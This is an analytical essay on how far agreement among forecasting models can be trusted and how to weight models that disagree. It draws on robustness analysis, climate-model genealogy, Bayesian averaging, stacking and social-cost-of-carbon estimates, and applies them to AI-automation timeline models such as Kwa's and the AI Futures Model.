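The philosopher Michael Weisberg describes four steps in *Robustness Analysis* (2005). The modeller finds a prediction shared by a varied group of models, identifies the common structure that produces it, states the link between the two as a claim about real systems, and looks for conditions that break the link. The result is always conditional, in that the prediction follows if the structure is present and nothing else interferes.

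Weisberg's example is a model of predators and prey in which the average number of predators is r/a and the average number of prey is m/(ab). Here r is the growth rate of the prey, m the death rate of the predators, a the rate at which predators catch prey, and b the rate at which they turn the catch into offspring. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so predators become rarer and prey more common. Adding a limit on how many prey the land can feed removes the original model's endless cycles, but the average number of prey is still m/(ab), so the pesticide still increases it. The effect also remains if the modeller limits how much each predator can eat.

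Weisberg accepts Orzack and Sober's point that agreement among models does not itself confirm the theorem. Confirmation comes from past success in describing such systems with this type of mathematics. Ecologists have a long record of such success, but the takeoff equations have none for the period when AI does the research. Weisberg also suggests that if sufficiently varied models all share a structure, the real system very likely has it too. This step is weaker than the rest, since modellers may all use a structure only because they learned it from one another.

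### Shared errors

Agreement can still raise the probability of a forecast if the models are unlikely to agree on a wrong answer. Suppose three models all forecast that a milestone will arrive before 2030, each is right about such questions 70 percent of the time, and a reader starts out undecided. If the models' errors are independent, their agreement should raise the reader's probability to 93 percent. If the models are always right or wrong together, three provide no more evidence than one, and the probability should rise only to 70 percent. If the reader thinks these two cases are equally likely, the probability should be 76 percent. Even a 10 percent chance that the models always err together lowers it from 93 to 87 percent.

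*When Climate Models Agree* (Parker 2011) examined what scientists can infer from such agreement. A hypothesis that the models agree on might be probably true, either because the models cover the plausible alternatives so well that at least one is probably right, or because the group has a good record on similar questions. Agreement might at least raise scientists' confidence significantly, or make their evidence more secure against a mistaken assumption. Parker concluded that, for interesting hypotheses about future climate, agreement among the models then available did not support any of these inferences.

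Climate models may not be independent of one another, because many share components or descend from earlier models. Two papers titled *Climate Model Genealogy*, by Masson and Knutti (2011) and by Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013), grouped models by how similar their simulated climates were. Models from the same institution clustered together, as did models from different institutions that used versions of the same atmosphere component. Successive generations of a model also resembled one another. Twenty models may therefore represent far fewer than twenty independent attempts to simulate the climate.

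Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, argues instead that agreement between models is reliable evidence only when the hypotheses being compared are mutually exclusive. For example, two AI models can agree that AI will automate research in 2032 while only one predicts an explosion afterward. Their agreement on the date supports neither kind of takeoff, because the date is compatible with both.

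### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Thomas Kwa's model for METR, published in February 2026, is the clearest attempt to check the AI Futures Model (AIFM) by simplifying it. The AIFM has 33 parameters and Kwa's model has 8. Kwa built it in about 15 hours and made several assumptions deliberately conservative. It consists of two equations:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α C^ζ S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / CS)^v)

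S is the efficiency of AI software, C is computing power, and L is the number of human researchers. The product CS is effective compute. The fraction of research tasks that AI can do is f, and E is the effective compute at which f reaches one half. People work only on the remaining tasks, so automating half the tasks doubles the number of people on each of the others. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and computing power, and β sets how fast software improvements get harder to find, as in Jones's equation.

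| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Tasks automated in January 2026 | 25 to 50 percent |
| 1/v, the slowness of automation | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's share of returns, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Total returns, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human researchers | Double every year until 2029, then grow 10 percent a year |
| Computing power | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly |

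Kwa describes these values as educated guesses, based on other timelines models and on asking around. Simulations using them give a median date of mid to late 2032 for automating 99 percent of AI research.

A short calculation comes close to Kwa's date. At the January 2026 rates, effective compute grows 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6). With 37.5 percent of tasks automated at the start and 1/v at 2.85, the middle of each range, reaching 99 percent takes about a two-million-fold increase, which would happen in 5.7 years, in September 2031. The slower growth in computing power after 2029 accounts for some of the difference from Kwa's date. If 1/v is 1.5 instead, the date is the end of 2028, and if it is 4.2, the spring of 2034.

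The feedback from automation adds little. With α at about 0.21, the middle of Kwa's ranges, going from 37.5 to 99 percent automation puts 62 times as many people on each remaining task but multiplies research output by only about 2.4. Software growth also can't explode within Kwa's ranges. Near full automation the growth exponent p is 1 + αv − β, which stays below 1 because αv never exceeds 0.23 and β never falls below 0.3. Software growth can accelerate in this model only if something outside it accelerates, such as the supply of chips.

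Kwa's sensitivity analysis varies one input at a time and draws the others at random. The median date depends most on β and 1/v. Setting β to 0.9 moves the median to 2034. Changing 1/v alone moves the median past 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6. At 3.6, effective compute must rise 37-fold to take automation from 50 to 73 percent. Labour's share matters little because labour and computing power are both growing fast.

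This analysis tests different numbers within a fixed form, which includes the logistic curve for f. Kwa chose that curve because it is the simplest one between 0 and 1, and because it seemed plausible that each further gain in capability would automate a constant fraction of the remaining work. If the last tasks are harder to automate than that, the date moves later. For example, if getting from 90 to 99 percent took twice as many orders of magnitude of effective compute as the logistic curve implies, that alone would add 2.7 years at the January 2026 growth rates.

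Kwa infers that the conclusions of the AIFM are "fairly robust to simplifications". The table shows what the comparison varied.

| | AI Futures Model | Kwa's model |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Sets the effective compute that the Automated Coder needs | Not used |
| Superexponential capability growth | Possible | Excluded |
| Automation | Eventually reaches 100 percent of coding | Approaches 100 percent of research and never reaches it |
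| Substitution between tasks | Weak | None |
| Labour and computing power | A shortage of one limits progress | More of either always helps |
| Research taste | Modelled separately | Left out |

Of these differences, removing the time horizon matters most, because changing the growth factor d can move the AIFM's date for the Automated Coder by two decades. Kwa excluded superexponential growth and still got the early 2030s, so a forecast of that date doesn't require a horizon that becomes infinite in finite time. Most of the other changes should also delay automation. The more generous treatment of labour and computing power is an exception, and the assumption that automated tasks never hold up the rest also looks generous.

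The two models still have much in common. Both use a version of Jones's equation for software, both make automation a logistic function of the logarithm of effective compute, and Kwa chose the path of computing power after 2030 to approximate the AIFM's. Kwa says the two main uncertainties in timelines are how to measure algorithmic progress and how effective compute translates into automation of real tasks. Both uncertainties concern the part the models share, so the models' agreement can't reduce either one. In Weisberg's terms, the theorem is that if effective compute keeps growing roughly as expected, and automation follows it along a logistic curve, AI will do nearly all AI research by the early to mid 2030s.

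Kwa goes further and expects any reasonable timelines model to give superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless someone deliberately slows progress or it hits a wall. A wall here means that growth in computing power and staff slows around 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and companies run out of useful new ways to spend resources. That exception covers most of the reasons a sceptic would give for a later date. Kwa could hardly test the model on earlier years, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

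### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

The August 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues compared methods within a single model. The AIFM requires an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The forecasters had previously estimated this only from METR's time horizon, and they added two other ways to estimate it, which they call anchors.

The time-horizon anchor works as before, with the same doubts about the required horizon and the shape of the trend.

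The coding-uplift anchor starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters extrapolate uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median inputs are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a forecast of May 2028. The table repeats this calculation with one change at a time.

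| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Months needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Required uplift of 32, the full model's median | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 4 today, from a survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift of 1.04 today, the low end of METR's measurements | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift itself grows exponentially, at the same initial pace | 33 | May 2029 |

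The main attraction of this anchor is that the required uplift, unlike the required horizon, hardly affects the date. But the date depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody has measured well. METR thinks its measurements are too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part in its study. The date also depends on the form of the extrapolation. In the last row, subtracting 1 from uplift before extrapolating brings the date forward by a year.

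The evidence for the doubling time is also thin. Surveys at Anthropic gave an uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 about seven months later, which implies a doubling time of about two months. But the earlier figure is a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool, and the later one is a geometric mean. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the estimate to 3.5 months because the later model was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

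In the full model, one module combines the work of human programmers and AI agents into a total amount of coding labour at each level of capability. The forecasters set today's uplift and its growth rate, and the module then determines the level at which AI can do all the coding. Uplift minus 1 grows roughly exponentially at first and faster as full automation approaches.

The revenue anchor relates the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer to Epoch's capabilities index. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which currently rises by about 15 points a year. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow and use a median of 5- to 7-fold a year. They then guess how much revenue a company would have when it first had an Automated Coder. If that guess is too low by a factor of ten, the forecast date moves 14 to 17 months later at those growth rates. Readers of the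 AI Futures Project's blog objected that wider adoption or generous financing can raise revenue without any gain in capability. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge similar problems, such as changes in how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers.

### How independent the three dates are

Kokotajlo wrote that the three methods had given "basically the same answer, independently", and that he had guessed the parameters without working out the results in his head. The anchors do rest on separate measurements, since METR tests AI on tasks, Anthropic surveys its staff, and companies report revenue. Staff exaggerating how much AI helps them would not affect the revenue figures, and a flaw in METR's tasks would not affect the surveys. Their agreement is therefore evidence that the old forecast was not merely a product of the time-horizon trend.

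The three versions share much of the rest of the model. Each anchor sets the effective compute that the Automated Coder requires, and the same simulation converts that into a date. The coding module uses today's uplift whichever anchor the forecasters select. All three versions also use the same projections of computing power and staff, which Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, calls somewhat rough and which nobody had updated since December 2025. If chip supply grows faster than projected, all three dates are too late.

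Such errors have already occurred. Until August, the program assumed that today's rate of progress was what human researchers would achieve without AI. As AI began to contribute more, this assumption would have made the model underestimate how much effective compute lay behind recent gains, and so forecast the Automated Coder too early. Comparing anchors would not have exposed the error, because all the anchors run on the same code. ErnestScribbler's check of METR's trend has the same limit, because every variation of the analysis used the same measurements of human completion times.

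Each forecaster also chose the inputs for all three anchors. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was already mid-2028 before the new anchors existed, as he and his colleagues reported in April. Someone who expects that date may find a 5-month doubling time more believable than 2 months or 10. Lifland and colleagues admit they could have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They say they did their best not to look at the results while choosing inputs, except that Lifland saw the output of the simplified uplift model before he set his own uplift parameters.

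The differences between forecasters also suggest that the date depends more on who chooses the inputs than on the anchor. In August the median for the Automated Coder was November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, a spread of 26 months, although all three used the same code and the same three anchors. Part of the gap comes from adjustments outside the model, since Lifland adds time for mistakes the model may contain, whereas Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier. Even so, the anchors' agreement under one person's guesses does not establish the date, because another person's guesses give quite different dates.

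One forecaster's estimates can have close medians and still be very uncertain. Kokotajlo's uplift anchor alone gave a median of October 2027, with an 80 percent interval from November 2026 to May 2031, according to figures a reader copied from his forecast page. Three estimates with intervals that wide can have medians within months of one another by chance, particularly if one person set them all.

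Kokotajlo also counted the track record of *AI 2027* as support. If progress continues at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60 percent it arrives in early 2028. This is weaker evidence than a fourth independent method would be, because he helped write the scenario and the comparison uses some of the same measurements, including coding uplift.

In a close parallel to the three anchors, Masson and Knutti found that versions of one climate model with altered parameters grouped together, apart from models with a different structure. The anchors differ by more than a parameter, since each uses its own data, but they share more than climate models from separate institutions usually do. Kwa's model is less closely related to the AIFM, with a different author and separate code. A team would provide a stronger test than another anchor inside the AIFM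 if it built its own model of research, made its own projections of computing power and chose its inputs before seeing anyone else's dates.

Kokotajlo responded proportionately by narrowing his forecast only slightly. The agreement did not signal the acceleration that METR reported at Anthropic in November.

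## How to average over models that disagree

Kokotajlo's three methods gave nearly the same date, but when models disagree, a forecaster who wants a single forecast has to decide how much weight to give each one. Statisticians have a standard formula for this, but it relies on an assumption that is false for AI forecasts and climate damage estimates.

### Bayesian model averaging

The standard method treats each model as a hypothesis that might be true, and weights its forecast by the probability that it is. If X is the event in question, such as a milestone arriving before 2030, then

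P(X) = w₁P(X | model 1) + w₂P(X | model 2) + …

and the weight on model k is

wₖ = πₖLₖ / (π₁L₁ + π₂L₂ + …)

Here πₖ is the prior weight, the probability the forecaster gave model k before looking at the data, and Lₖ is the probability of the observed data under model k. Suppose a forecaster starts with two models at 50 percent each, and the data were twice as probable under the first. The weights become 67 and 33 percent. If the milestone has an 80 percent chance under the first model and a 20 percent chance under the second, the weighted average is 60 percent.

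Most models have adjustable parameters, so Lₖ is an average over all the values the forecaster thought possible beforehand. The weights therefore depend on how wide a range the forecaster allowed, even when that choice hardly affects anything else. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, give the example of a parameter that the data place between −1 and 1, with a normal prior centred on 0 and a standard deviation of 10. Widening the standard deviation to 100 barely changes the parameter estimate, but it cuts the model's Lₖ roughly tenfold, because the prior now puts more probability on values that the data rule out. If the model and a single rival had equal weights before, the model's weight falls from 50 percent to about 9 percent.

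Time-horizon curves can have the same problem. Unlike the plain exponential, the curve with shrinking doubling times has a shrink rate, so its weight depends partly on how wide a range of shrink rates the forecaster considered. The data may not help much either, because titotal found two curves that fitted METR's eleven points almost equally well. When the Ls are nearly equal, the formula returns roughly the prior weights.

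### When none of the models is true

The weights always add up to 100 percent, so the formula gives no probability to the possibility that every model on the list is wrong. Statisticians call the list M, and they call the situation M-closed if the list includes the true model. In the M-complete case, the list leaves out the true model, but the forecaster has some idea of what it is and uses simpler models for convenience. In the M-open case, the forecaster knows that the list leaves out the true model and cannot write that model down. Forecasts of AI takeoff are M-open, and so are estimates of damage at 5 degrees of warming. *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking*, a 2024 paper, notes that the usual software assumes the M-closed case and by default gives the models a non-informative prior.

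More data make the problem worse. Suppose both models are wrong and start with equal weight, but each new observation is on average 1.1 times as probable under the first. The first model has 91 percent of the weight after 24 observations and 99.99 percent after 100. Yao and colleagues point out that when none of the candidate models is true, the method eventually picks the single model closest to the truth, even if that model is far from it. The averaged forecast then has the same narrow range as that model's forecast, even though the model is wrong.

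A forecaster in 1960 could have averaged von Foerster's hyperbola with steady growth of 2 percent a year. Steady growth fits past population badly, since tracing it back from 3 billion people leaves a single person in the ninth century. It would have got almost no weight, and the average would have been almost identical to the hyperbola. Other weights would not have made the forecast accurate, because both curves overshoot the actual population of 2023. An average cannot give an outcome more probability than it has under the most favourable model in the set.

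### Stacking

Another approach is to drop the question of which model is true and look for the combination that predicts best. In stacking, which David Wolpert introduced in 1992 for single-number predictions, the modeller hides one observation at a time, fits each model to the rest, and records the probability each gave to the hidden one. The weights are whatever non-negative numbers, adding up to 1, maximise

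the average over i of log[w₁p₁(yᵢ) + w₂p₂(yᵢ) + …]

where pₖ(yᵢ) is the probability model k gave to observation i while it was hidden. Yao and colleagues extended the method from single numbers to whole probability distributions in this way.

Stacking and Bayesian averaging can give very different weights. Take two models with no adjustable parameters and 100 past events. In 60 of the events, model A gave the actual outcome a probability of 40 percent and model B gave it 10 percent. In the other 40, the probabilities were reversed. Bayesian averaging favours A by 4²⁰, or about a trillion to one. Stacking gives A a weight of 67 percent and B 33 percent, because B predicts much better in the 40 cases that A gets badly wrong. The geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the actual outcomes is 25.5 percent for the stacked forecast and 23.0 percent for A alone.

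Yao and colleagues recommend stacking for M-open problems based on simulations and real data, but the theory behind it is less complete. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) proves that, with enough data, stacking approaches the best Bayesian choice in the M-complete case. The proof does not extend to the M-open case, which has no defined truth to converge to.

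In AI forecasting, the practical obstacle to weighting forecasting models by accuracy is choosing which data to score them on. Leaving out an AI model release from the middle of METR's series tests whether a curve can fill a gap, but forecasters need to know whether it can extend the series. They can leave out the latest releases instead, as Epoch AI did, but the weights then reflect accuracy over six months, while the forecasts have to cover years. Neither test works for takeoff, because there are no takeoff data to leave out.

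Yao and colleagues would ideally avoid choosing weights by building one larger model that contains the others as special cases. The AI Futures Project did something like this when it replaced its mixture of three rules for the doubling time with a single growth factor, d. But Lifland still had to choose a distribution for d, and the 10 percent probability he puts on values of 1 or more is in effect the weight on non-superexponential growth.

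### Two forms and one median

A small example shows how much the weights can affect an averaged forecast. Suppose one form of the equations spreads the probability of a milestone's arrival evenly between 2027 and 2029, and another spreads it evenly between 2031 and 2039. The table shows the averaged forecast for several weights on the first form.

| Weight on the early form | Median | Mean | Chance of arrival by 2029 |
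|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 2034.4 | 2034.1 | 13% |
| 40% | 2032.3 | 2032.2 | 40% |
| 49% | 2031.2 | 2031.6 | 49% |
| 51% | 2029.0 | 2031.4 | 51% |
| 60% | 2028.7 | 2030.8 | 60% |

With 40 percent of the weight on the early form, the median falls a little way into the later range, because the early form supplies only 40 of the 50 percentage points of probability needed to reach the median. With 60 percent, it falls inside the early range. The median moves by 3.6 years with no new data and no change to either form. More than half of that shift happens between weights of 49 and 51 percent, and nobody can judge the form of an equation to within two percentage points.

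Data 2.25 times as probable under the early form as under the late one could justify raising the early form's weight from 40 to 60 percent. But this factor is smaller than the one in Yao and colleagues' example. If the early form started at 60 percent and its author made the prior on one harmless parameter ten times as wide, the form's weight would drop to 13 percent and the median would move to 2034.4.

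The average can also fall on a date that has little or no probability under either form. With 60 percent on the early form, the mean is 2030.8, which has zero probability under both. The same can happen with the median if each form has 90 percent of its probability in its own range and the other 10 percent spread evenly from 2027 to 2039. With 53 percent on the early form, the median is then in October 2029, and that year has less than a 1 percent probability under each form.

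Averaging the dates instead of the probabilities does more damage. A forecaster who gives the forms equal weight and averages their 10th percentiles, 20th percentiles and so on gets an even spread from 2029 to 2034. That forecast puts 40 percent of the probability on the gap between the two forms' ranges and none on 2027 and 2028, where the early form puts all of its probability.

The mean moves more smoothly than the median, but in the standard takeoff model it can be infinite. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) warns that under exponential or hyperbolic growth the uncertainty widens so fast that neither the mean nor the median may be much use for decisions. Both may also be of little use in the two-form example, because someone preparing for 2028 would probably act differently from someone preparing for 2035, and a plan built around 2031 might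 suit neither.

### The weights in AI forecasts

AI forecasters already average over forms, and they set the weights by judgement. In the April 2025 model, each simulated run first drew one of the three rules for the doubling time, using Lifland and Jurkovic's probabilities, and then worked out a date. This is Bayesian averaging with the prior weights (π) but without the likelihoods (L). Recent speed-ups were part of the case for shrinking doublings, so the measurements did influence the weights, but only through the forecasters' judgement. Lifland's probability for some kind of superexponential growth has since risen from 45 to about 90 percent. In the two-form example, the same change in the weight on the early form would move the median from late 2031 to early 2028.

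In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began running its model separately on each of its three anchors (coding uplift, time horizon and revenue) and combining the results as a weighted mixture, with each forecaster choosing the weights. The forecasters give coding uplift the most weight because they think it is clearer what uplift an Automated Coder implies than what time horizon or revenue it implies, and because they expect the uplift trend to stay closer to exponential. They also note that time horizon is easier to measure than uplift and reflects AI coding ability more directly than revenue does. These are sensible reasons for trusting a method in principle, but nobody can check the anchors' predictions of when an Automated Coder will arrive until one does.

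*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) extrapolated the revenue of frontier AI companies, then about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year, to $100 trillion at the end of 2031. The forecasters let this influence their overall views without giving it an explicit weight, and warned that revenue trends change all the time. They later gave revenue an explicit weight, which at least lets readers change it.

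The anchor weights make little difference to Kokotajlo's median, because the median of a mixture always lies between the lowest and highest medians of its parts, and his three were close together. The forecasters make much larger adjustments afterwards, to allow for what the model leaves out. Halstead thought a 70 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, and nearly 90 percent by January 2035, was too confident, and cut the figures to 60 and 80 percent. This is equivalent to giving between 11 and 14 percent of the weight to an unnamed extra model in which the Automated Coder does not arrive before 2035.

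Because the model's equations leave out AI's effect on chip production, Halstead also capped each simulated takeoff at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability for each of the four options. He then gave each run a 25 percent chance of a minimum length of six months, to allow for research steps that can't be sped up. This is also model averaging, with round-number weights on four assumptions about chips and two about delays.

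Adjustments like these are about the only way to allow for an M-open problem, and they are as uncertain as the models. Lifland moved his forecasts later to allow for unknown mistakes in the April 2025 model. In August he thought that had been right, so he made another, smaller adjustment. His August median of January 2030 soon looked too late, since by November he and his colleagues expected a harder milestone in 2027. Whatever the model was missing apparently made progress faster.

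The forecasters differ most about how late the Automated Coder might arrive. In August their 10th percentiles were within five months of one another, according to Lifland and colleagues, but their 90th percentiles were April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland. Averaging the three forecasts equally would give about a two-thirds chance of arrival by January 2030, while the individual forecasts give nearly 90 percent for Kokotajlo, 60 for Halstead and 50 for Lifland. Sarma and colleagues argue that structured disagreement is more useful to decision-makers than consensus, and the average does hide that one forecaster is nearly sure and another is undecided.

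### One model, one vote

Forecasters who distrust their own judgement can give every model the same weight. Climate scientists did this for years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2007 assessment, which covered about 25 models, relied largely on simple averages across models.

*The end of model democracy?* (Knutti 2010) compares using several climate models to checking the weather forecast for a garden party. Reading a second newspaper's forecast adds little, because both newspapers take their forecasts from the same few weather models. Climate models overlap in the same way, and studies suggested that a set of 25 behaved like five to ten independent models. If errors are independent, averaging 25 models cuts the typical error to a fifth of a single model's. With five to ten independent models, the error only falls to between a third and just under a half, so counting all 25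 as independent gives an uncertainty about half as large as it should be.

The models were also not a fair sample of the possibilities. Any group could contribute, and each sent its best version, calibrated to the same observations as the others. No group tried to build an extreme model. Knutti also suspected some social pressure, since it is easier to be near the middle of the range when nobody can measure the quantity.

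Equal weights also depend on how the forecaster counts models. Epoch AI's comparison of AI trends used eight curves, five of which accelerate smoothly. Weighting each curve equally would put 62.5 percent of the weight on smooth acceleration only because the researchers included five versions of it. A forecaster could first divide the weight equally among straight lines, broken lines and smooth curves, which would cut the figure to 33 percent, but that grouping is also a judgement.

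Knutti did not have a replacement ready. Weather forecasters can check a model the next day and weight it by its record, but no one can check a climate model's projection for 2100 until long after the model has been replaced. Scientists can score models on the present climate, but he found that in most cases those scores were weakly related or unrelated to the projections. One exception is rainfall in Australia's Murray-Darling basin, where the models that best matched present conditions also gave more similar projections. Throwing out a few models that violate basic physics is less controversial than ranking the rest.

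He warned most strongly against giving models less weight because they are outliers. Doing so gives models more weight for resembling one another, even if they do so because of a shared mistake, and it produces overconfidence. He thought scientists would learn more from an extreme model and how it fails than from another model in the middle of the range. For AI, this is a reason to keep both the curves that plateau and the ones that grow explosively in the average, unless a forecaster has a reason to drop them other than their distance from the rest.

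### How much the choice of model matters

If the choice of model made little difference, the weights would not matter much. Climate economists have measured how much the choice matters by comparing the spread of results within each model, as its parameters vary, with the spread between the models' average results.

In *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (2018), Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues varied population growth, productivity growth and climate sensitivity in six integrated assessment models, including DICE. The larger models were impractical to run thousands of times, so each team ran its model on a grid of values. The researchers then fitted a simple equation to each model's results and used it to estimate outcomes for a million random combinations of the three inputs.

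Uncertainty about parameters contributed more than the choice of model to the spread of every output except the social cost of carbon. The six models' median projections of warming by 2100 lay between 3.6 and 4.2 degrees. The standard deviation of the models' means was 0.26 degrees, compared with 0.95 for the total uncertainty, so treating the spread between models as the whole uncertainty would understate it almost fourfold. Gillingham and colleagues suggest that the central projections match so well because modellers have compared their results before and may have revised their models to agree, which is the convergence Knutti worried about.

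Only three of the models could calculate the social cost of carbon. The spread between them was 80 percent of the total standard deviation, or 64 percent of the variance. The median was $18 a tonne in DICE, $15 in WITCH and $2 in FUND. DICE and WITCH use similar quadratic damage functions and FUND does not.

Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, found a much larger role for structure. They collected 1,823 estimates from 147 studies and recorded whether each used any of nine departures from a DICE-like model, such as damages that permanently lower economic growth, climate tipping points, and nature that money cannot replace. Adding all nine, with everything else the same, raised the median social cost of carbon from $124 to $245 a tonne. Discounting still accounted for the largest share, 25 percent, of the variation they could explain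 among the published estimates.

Moore and colleagues also tested how the choice of weights changes the average. When each of the 147 papers counted equally, the mean was $132. They then asked the papers' authors whether including each feature gives better estimates. These experts gave every feature much more weight than the literature did. Better modelling of the Earth system, for example, had a weight of 69 percent among the experts and 23 percent in the literature. The researchers trained a random forest, a set of decision trees that sort estimates by their features, and used it to reweight the literature towards the experts' views on structure and discount rates. The mean rose to $283.

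There are reasons to be careful with that number. Some experts were judging features they had added to models themselves, and only 68 of the 176 replied, though the researchers found no sign that this biased the results. The method of combination also matters, since a regression that used the experts' weights and multiplied the effects of the features together gave a mean of $633. The random forest can draw only on published combinations, and few studies include more than one or two of the nine features, so it cannot estimate what happens when many of them interact.

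The two studies need not conflict. Gillingham and colleagues studied mostly temperature, emissions and output, while Moore and colleagues studied only the social cost of carbon, the one result for which Gillingham and colleagues also found that models mattered more. A comparison can also reveal differences only among the structures it includes. Moore and colleagues note that earlier comparisons used a few models with similar structures, and Gillingham and colleagues say they did not study different approaches to damages, which they call one of the key uncertainties.

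The two-form example shows how much the result can depend on the choice of models. Suppose a researcher gives equal weight to the form that spreads arrival over 2031 to 2039 and a similar form that spreads it over 2032 to 2040. The standard deviation of the two means is 21 percent of the total standard deviation, and the researcher concludes that parameters matter far more than structure. If the researcher replaces the similar form with the 2027 to 2029 form, the figure is 90 percent.

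Comparing Kwa's model with the AI Futures Model would probably resemble the first case, since they share much of their structure. Setting the growth factor d to 1 inside the AI Futures Model would make a much larger difference.

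## How to report structural assumptions and act on them

An averaged forecast depends heavily on which models it includes, so readers need to see that choice as well as the result. Climate agencies have tried several ways of showing it. The US government used the most elaborate one for its official estimate of the social cost of carbon, and withdrew the estimate in 2025.

### Grids, modules and verbal scales

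US agencies have used estimates of the social cost of carbon since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). In 2010 an interagency working group gave the agencies a common set of values. It used three models (DICE, PAGE and FUND) with five scenarios for population, output and emissions, at discount rates of 2.5, 3 and 5 percent. The group ran each of the 45 combinations 10,000 times, with different draws for uncertain inputs such as climate sensitivity. For each discount rate, it published the mean across models and scenarios, weighted equally. It also published the 95th percentile at 3 percent to represent unexpectedly severe damage.

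Agencies could therefore see how much the answer depended on the discount rate, but the mean hid the disagreement between the models. Pindyck points out that the group never claimed 3 percent was correct. It was a mid-range number that all the members could accept, which is a good reason to publish the other rates beside it. The same reasoning supports publishing each model's estimate. In the comparison by Gillingham and colleagues, FUND gave $2 a tonne and DICE gave $18, so their mean is far from both.

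In *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017), the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine advised the group to stop running whole models side by side and instead use four modules, for socioeconomic projections, climate, damages and discounting. Specialists would build each module, and the government would update the estimates about every five years. Whole models such as DICE and FUND differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to trace a gap between their estimates to one equation. With modules, an analyst can replace one damage function with another, hold the rest fixed and measure the effect.

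The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) followed this advice in 2023 and used three damage modules. Two of them, DSCIM and GIVE, add up damage by category. The third is a single curve fitted to published damage estimates. Prest (2025), in *Comments on Chapter 11*, reproduces the results for a tonne emitted in 2030 at a near-term discount rate of 2 percent.

| Damage module | Total | From farming | From everything else |
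|---|---|---|---|
| DSCIM | $233 | $4 | $229 |
| GIVE | $219 | $103 | $116 |
| Curve fitted to published estimates | $238 | Not separated | Not separated |

The EPA averaged the three totals to get $230, compared with the interagency group's earlier central figure of $62 for the same year. The three totals are within 9 percent of one another, but farming accounts for nearly half of GIVE's total and almost none of DSCIM's. DSCIM's damages from everything else are twice GIVE's. The components differ so much that the agreement between the two modules' totals is probably partly luck. Readers can see this only because the EPA published the breakdown.

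The form of the discounting module mattered more than the choice among damage modules. Prest reports that at 3 percent, the estimate from GIVE's developers falls from $194 with a constant rate to $61 when the rate moves with economic growth. At 2 percent, it falls from $1,557 to $168. With a constant rate, simulated futures with very fast growth add enormous damages to the average. Linking the rate to growth discounts those futures more heavily because the people in them are rich.

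The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports uncertainty in words, on two scales. Likelihood is a probability, so "very likely" means at least 90 percent and "likely" means at least 66 percent. Confidence is a judgement, from very low to very high, about the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. The IPCC's 2021 assessment rated it very likely that the main Atlantic circulation will weaken this century, with high confidence in the decline and low confidence in its size.

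The panel has also used its likelihood ratings to allow for structural error. Its 2013 assessment gave only a "likely" rating to the range that contained 90 percent of climate models' warming projections. That raised the chance of an outcome outside the range from 10 percent to as much as 34 percent. The IPCC chose the size of this increase by judgement, as Halstead did in cutting the AI Futures Model's probabilities, but it applied one published rule to every scenario.

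### The withdrawal of the US figure

President Trump's executive order of 20 January 2025, *Unleashing American Energy* (2025), disbanded the interagency group and withdrew its estimates. The stated grounds included "a poor basis in empirical science", politicisation and the lack of a foundation in legislation. In May, Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies that they would need to put a money value on emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (Chemnick, 2025) reported that the guidance revoked the EPA's central value of $190 a tonne for emissions in 2020.

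*Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* (Clark, 2025) concluded that agencies should not monetise the harm from emissions, citing eight sources of uncertainty. Most would be familiar to Pindyck, including damages, future growth, technology and the discount rate. The first, whether emissions are changing the climate at all, is not a criticism of economic models. Pindyck had reached nearly the opposite conclusion from similar premises. He wrote that economists need not "throw up our hands and give up on the estimation of the SCC", and he thought the chance of a catastrophe might justify a high SCC.

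In July the US Department of Energy published a critical review of climate science. Its economics chapter, *Climate Change, the Economy, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2025), describes estimates of the social cost of carbon as "if-then" statements that are only as good as their assumptions. This is also true of every AI forecast. Prest replied that all estimates combine data with assumptions, so the description does not distinguish the social cost of carbon from other estimates.

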